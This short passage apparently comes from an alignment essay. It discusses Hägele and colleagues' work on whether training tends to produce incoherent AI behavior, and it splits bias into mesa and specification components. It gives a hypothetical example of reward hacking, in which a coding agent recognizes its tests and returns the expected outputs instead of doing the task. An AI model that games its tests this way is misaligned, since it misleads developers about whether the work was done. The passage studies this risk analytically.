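A property's rarity among all possible systems is weak evidence of how often training produces it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that we should generally expect incoherence, because behaviors that consistently optimize one fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of everything a complex system could do. But systems that play good chess are also a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems, and training finds some of them.

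They draw a different conclusion for cases where the training objective is itself wrong. They divide bias into the model's average departure from the objective it was trained on and that objective's departure from what the developers intended:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

In the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, the second kind of bias was negligible because the tests had answer keys or other clear measures of success. It may be larger on other tasks. For example, if developers reward a coding agent for passing a set of tests, a program that recognizes those tests and returns the expected outputs earns the full reward without doing the job. More capable models may bring both the variance and the first kind of bias close to zero, and the researchers worry that the second kind would then make up most of the error. An agent with mostly that kind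 of error would be nearly ideal by the utility function that training rewarded, but a faster machine would not bring that function any closer to what the developers wanted.
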